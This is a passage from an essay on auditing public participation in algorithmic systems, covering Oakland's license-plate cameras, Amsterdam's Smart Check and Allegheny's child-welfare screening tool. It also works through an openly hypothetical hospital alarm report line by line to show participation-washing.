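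The opposition seems to have changed the terms of the deal. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, an aggregator's summary, lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits and a new tender within 18 months. An auditor should therefore record that the council refused the main demand but changed the conditions. The yearly reviews have also continued. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commissions Agenda* (2026) shows that the commission examined the police's annual report on plate readers in June 2026.

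Oakland's example also weakens the claim that official records filter out objections to a system itself. The city's comment page, *OPD Community Safety Camera*, keeps residents' own words, including "Please vote NO". Amsterdam's research site likewise lists the Participation Council's reasons for advising the city to stop Smart Check. An auditor still has to find out whether anybody answered these objections.

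### What three cases can support

Pandey and Saxena chose their three cases to show the trap at different stages, so finding it in all of them is a weak test. The cases can show that the trap happens and suggest how, but not how often. Because Oakland is the only partial success, they also can't show which of its four conditions mattered, or whether its politics explain the difference.

They reply that their cases need to be varied, not typical. They say a single public-sector AI system would prove them wrong if good participatory design had made it genuinely accountable to a community without any outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. The test is fair, but somebody should define "genuinely accountable" before looking for a counterexample, or it will be too easy to dismiss one.

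Their method also depends on knowing what people said outside the official record. They planned to include one community document for each case, but their list for Allegheny contains none. They rely instead on separate research by Brown and others, published in 2019, for the families' objections. Two of those researchers had helped build the tool, so people close to the project knew of the objections by then, even if the objections weren't in the county's records.

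An auditor can ask for the material behind an official summary. In a public records request titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Lipton asked the county for the minutes of all six meetings and the number of times staff had overruled the tool's highest scores. The county responded with files.

Minutes are official records too, so the auditor should also interview several participants, including some who left early or refused to come. She can ask each what they most wanted to change or stop, then look for it in the report. If three people describe the same objection and the report omits it, Pandey and Saxena's explanation looks likely. An organisation can reduce the problem by adding a category for "should not be used at all" to its decision log. Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish such demands, but they warn that better records don't shift power by themselves.

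### Can an audit ask too much?

If a hospital expects an auditor to condemn any project that doesn't give nurses a veto, it may stop consulting them. The auditor can avoid this by judging each project against what the hospital claims about it, so that a small consultation passes as long as the hospital describes it as one.

Participation also costs money and tires people out. Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that consultation is often too expensive to repeat as a product spreads to new places. Auditors add to the burden when they ask participants for another interview. These are good reasons to hold fewer meetings and hold them earlier, since one meeting before the contract is signed can achieve more than five afterwards. Organisations should also pay people for audit interviews, and bodies like Oakland's commission need paid staff. Organisations should collect comments only if they can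 afford to answer them.

The worry about vetoes is harder to answer. Van Geuns wants public boards that can veto uses of AI, and wants communities to be able to halt systems that harm them. Bondre explains that weaker arrangements seldom end in refusal because funders expect the team to build something, and project schedules are based on the same expectation.

But Allegheny's tool may well have protected some children who would have been left at risk if families had vetoed it in 2016. According to the county's summary of a Stanford evaluation, staff using the tool identified more children who needed help without investigating a larger share of reports, and the gap between Black and white children in the cases they opened narrowed. This was not a randomised trial, and children whom staff decided not to investigate were no less likely to be reported again. Pandey and Saxena cite research by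 H.-F. Cheng and others, who found that the racial disparity in investigations would have been 20% if staff had simply followed the algorithm, but was 9% when staff used their own judgement. So the tool's results depended partly on staff being free to overrule it.

Those children are also affected non-users, and parents under investigation cannot speak for all of them. This is a strong argument against giving one group an absolute veto. A panel of parents, caseworkers and adults who grew up in care might work better. It could suspend the tool until the county answers a specific objection, and elected officials could overrule it only by a public vote with written reasons. The panel could also allow a limited trial when the disagreement is about facts.

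### One report, line by line

Suppose that a second hospital buys the same patient alarm and publishes this account of its consultation:

> We designed our new alarm in partnership with patients and staff. Six workshops attracted 214 attendances. Participants represented the whole hospital community. In our survey, 91% supported the alarm. We incorporated all feedback, including a request to send alerts to nurses' handsets. Some comments were outside the scope of the project. Our board approved the launch. We thank everyone who took part.

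An auditor obtains the contract, sign-in sheets, survey forms and recordings. She traces 20 comments and interviews five participants.

| Line | What she finds | Her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "in partnership" | The hospital signed the contract in January and held the first workshop in March. Only the settings were still open. | False. This was consultation. |
| "214 attendances" | 130 different people came, many of them more than once. | True, but not a result. |
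| "the whole hospital community" | 112 were day staff, nine were night nurses and nine were former patients. None of the patients had taken the heart drug. | False. The people most at risk were missing. |
| "91% supported the alarm" | 58 people filled in the form, and 53 agreed that they "support safer care with the new alarm". | Misleading. The question invites a yes, and 53 is only 41% of those who came. |
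| "incorporated all feedback" | A night nurse suggested the handset alerts in April. They were not in the vendor's earlier plans, and the vendor added them in June. Five of the 20 comments have no recorded decision. | One real change, and a false claim about the rest. |
| "outside the scope" | On a recording, two nurses ask the hospital to keep the alarm off the heart ward until somebody tests it on patients taking the drug. Nobody answers them. | A safety warning that the hospital ignored. |
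| "Our board approved the launch" | The board could have cancelled the order, but nobody told it about the nurses' request. | Someone could have stopped the project, but didn't know of the reason to. |
| "We thank everyone" | None of the five participants has heard what the hospital decided. | No reply. |

She concludes that the hospital held a consultation, made one useful change because of it, and misreported it as a partnership. This is participation-washing, even though every number in the report is accurate. She asks the hospital to correct the first line, publish the two nurses' request with an answer, and write to everyone who took part. Before drafting any of this, she phones the head of patient safety and asks for the old alarms to be restored on the heart ward that night.
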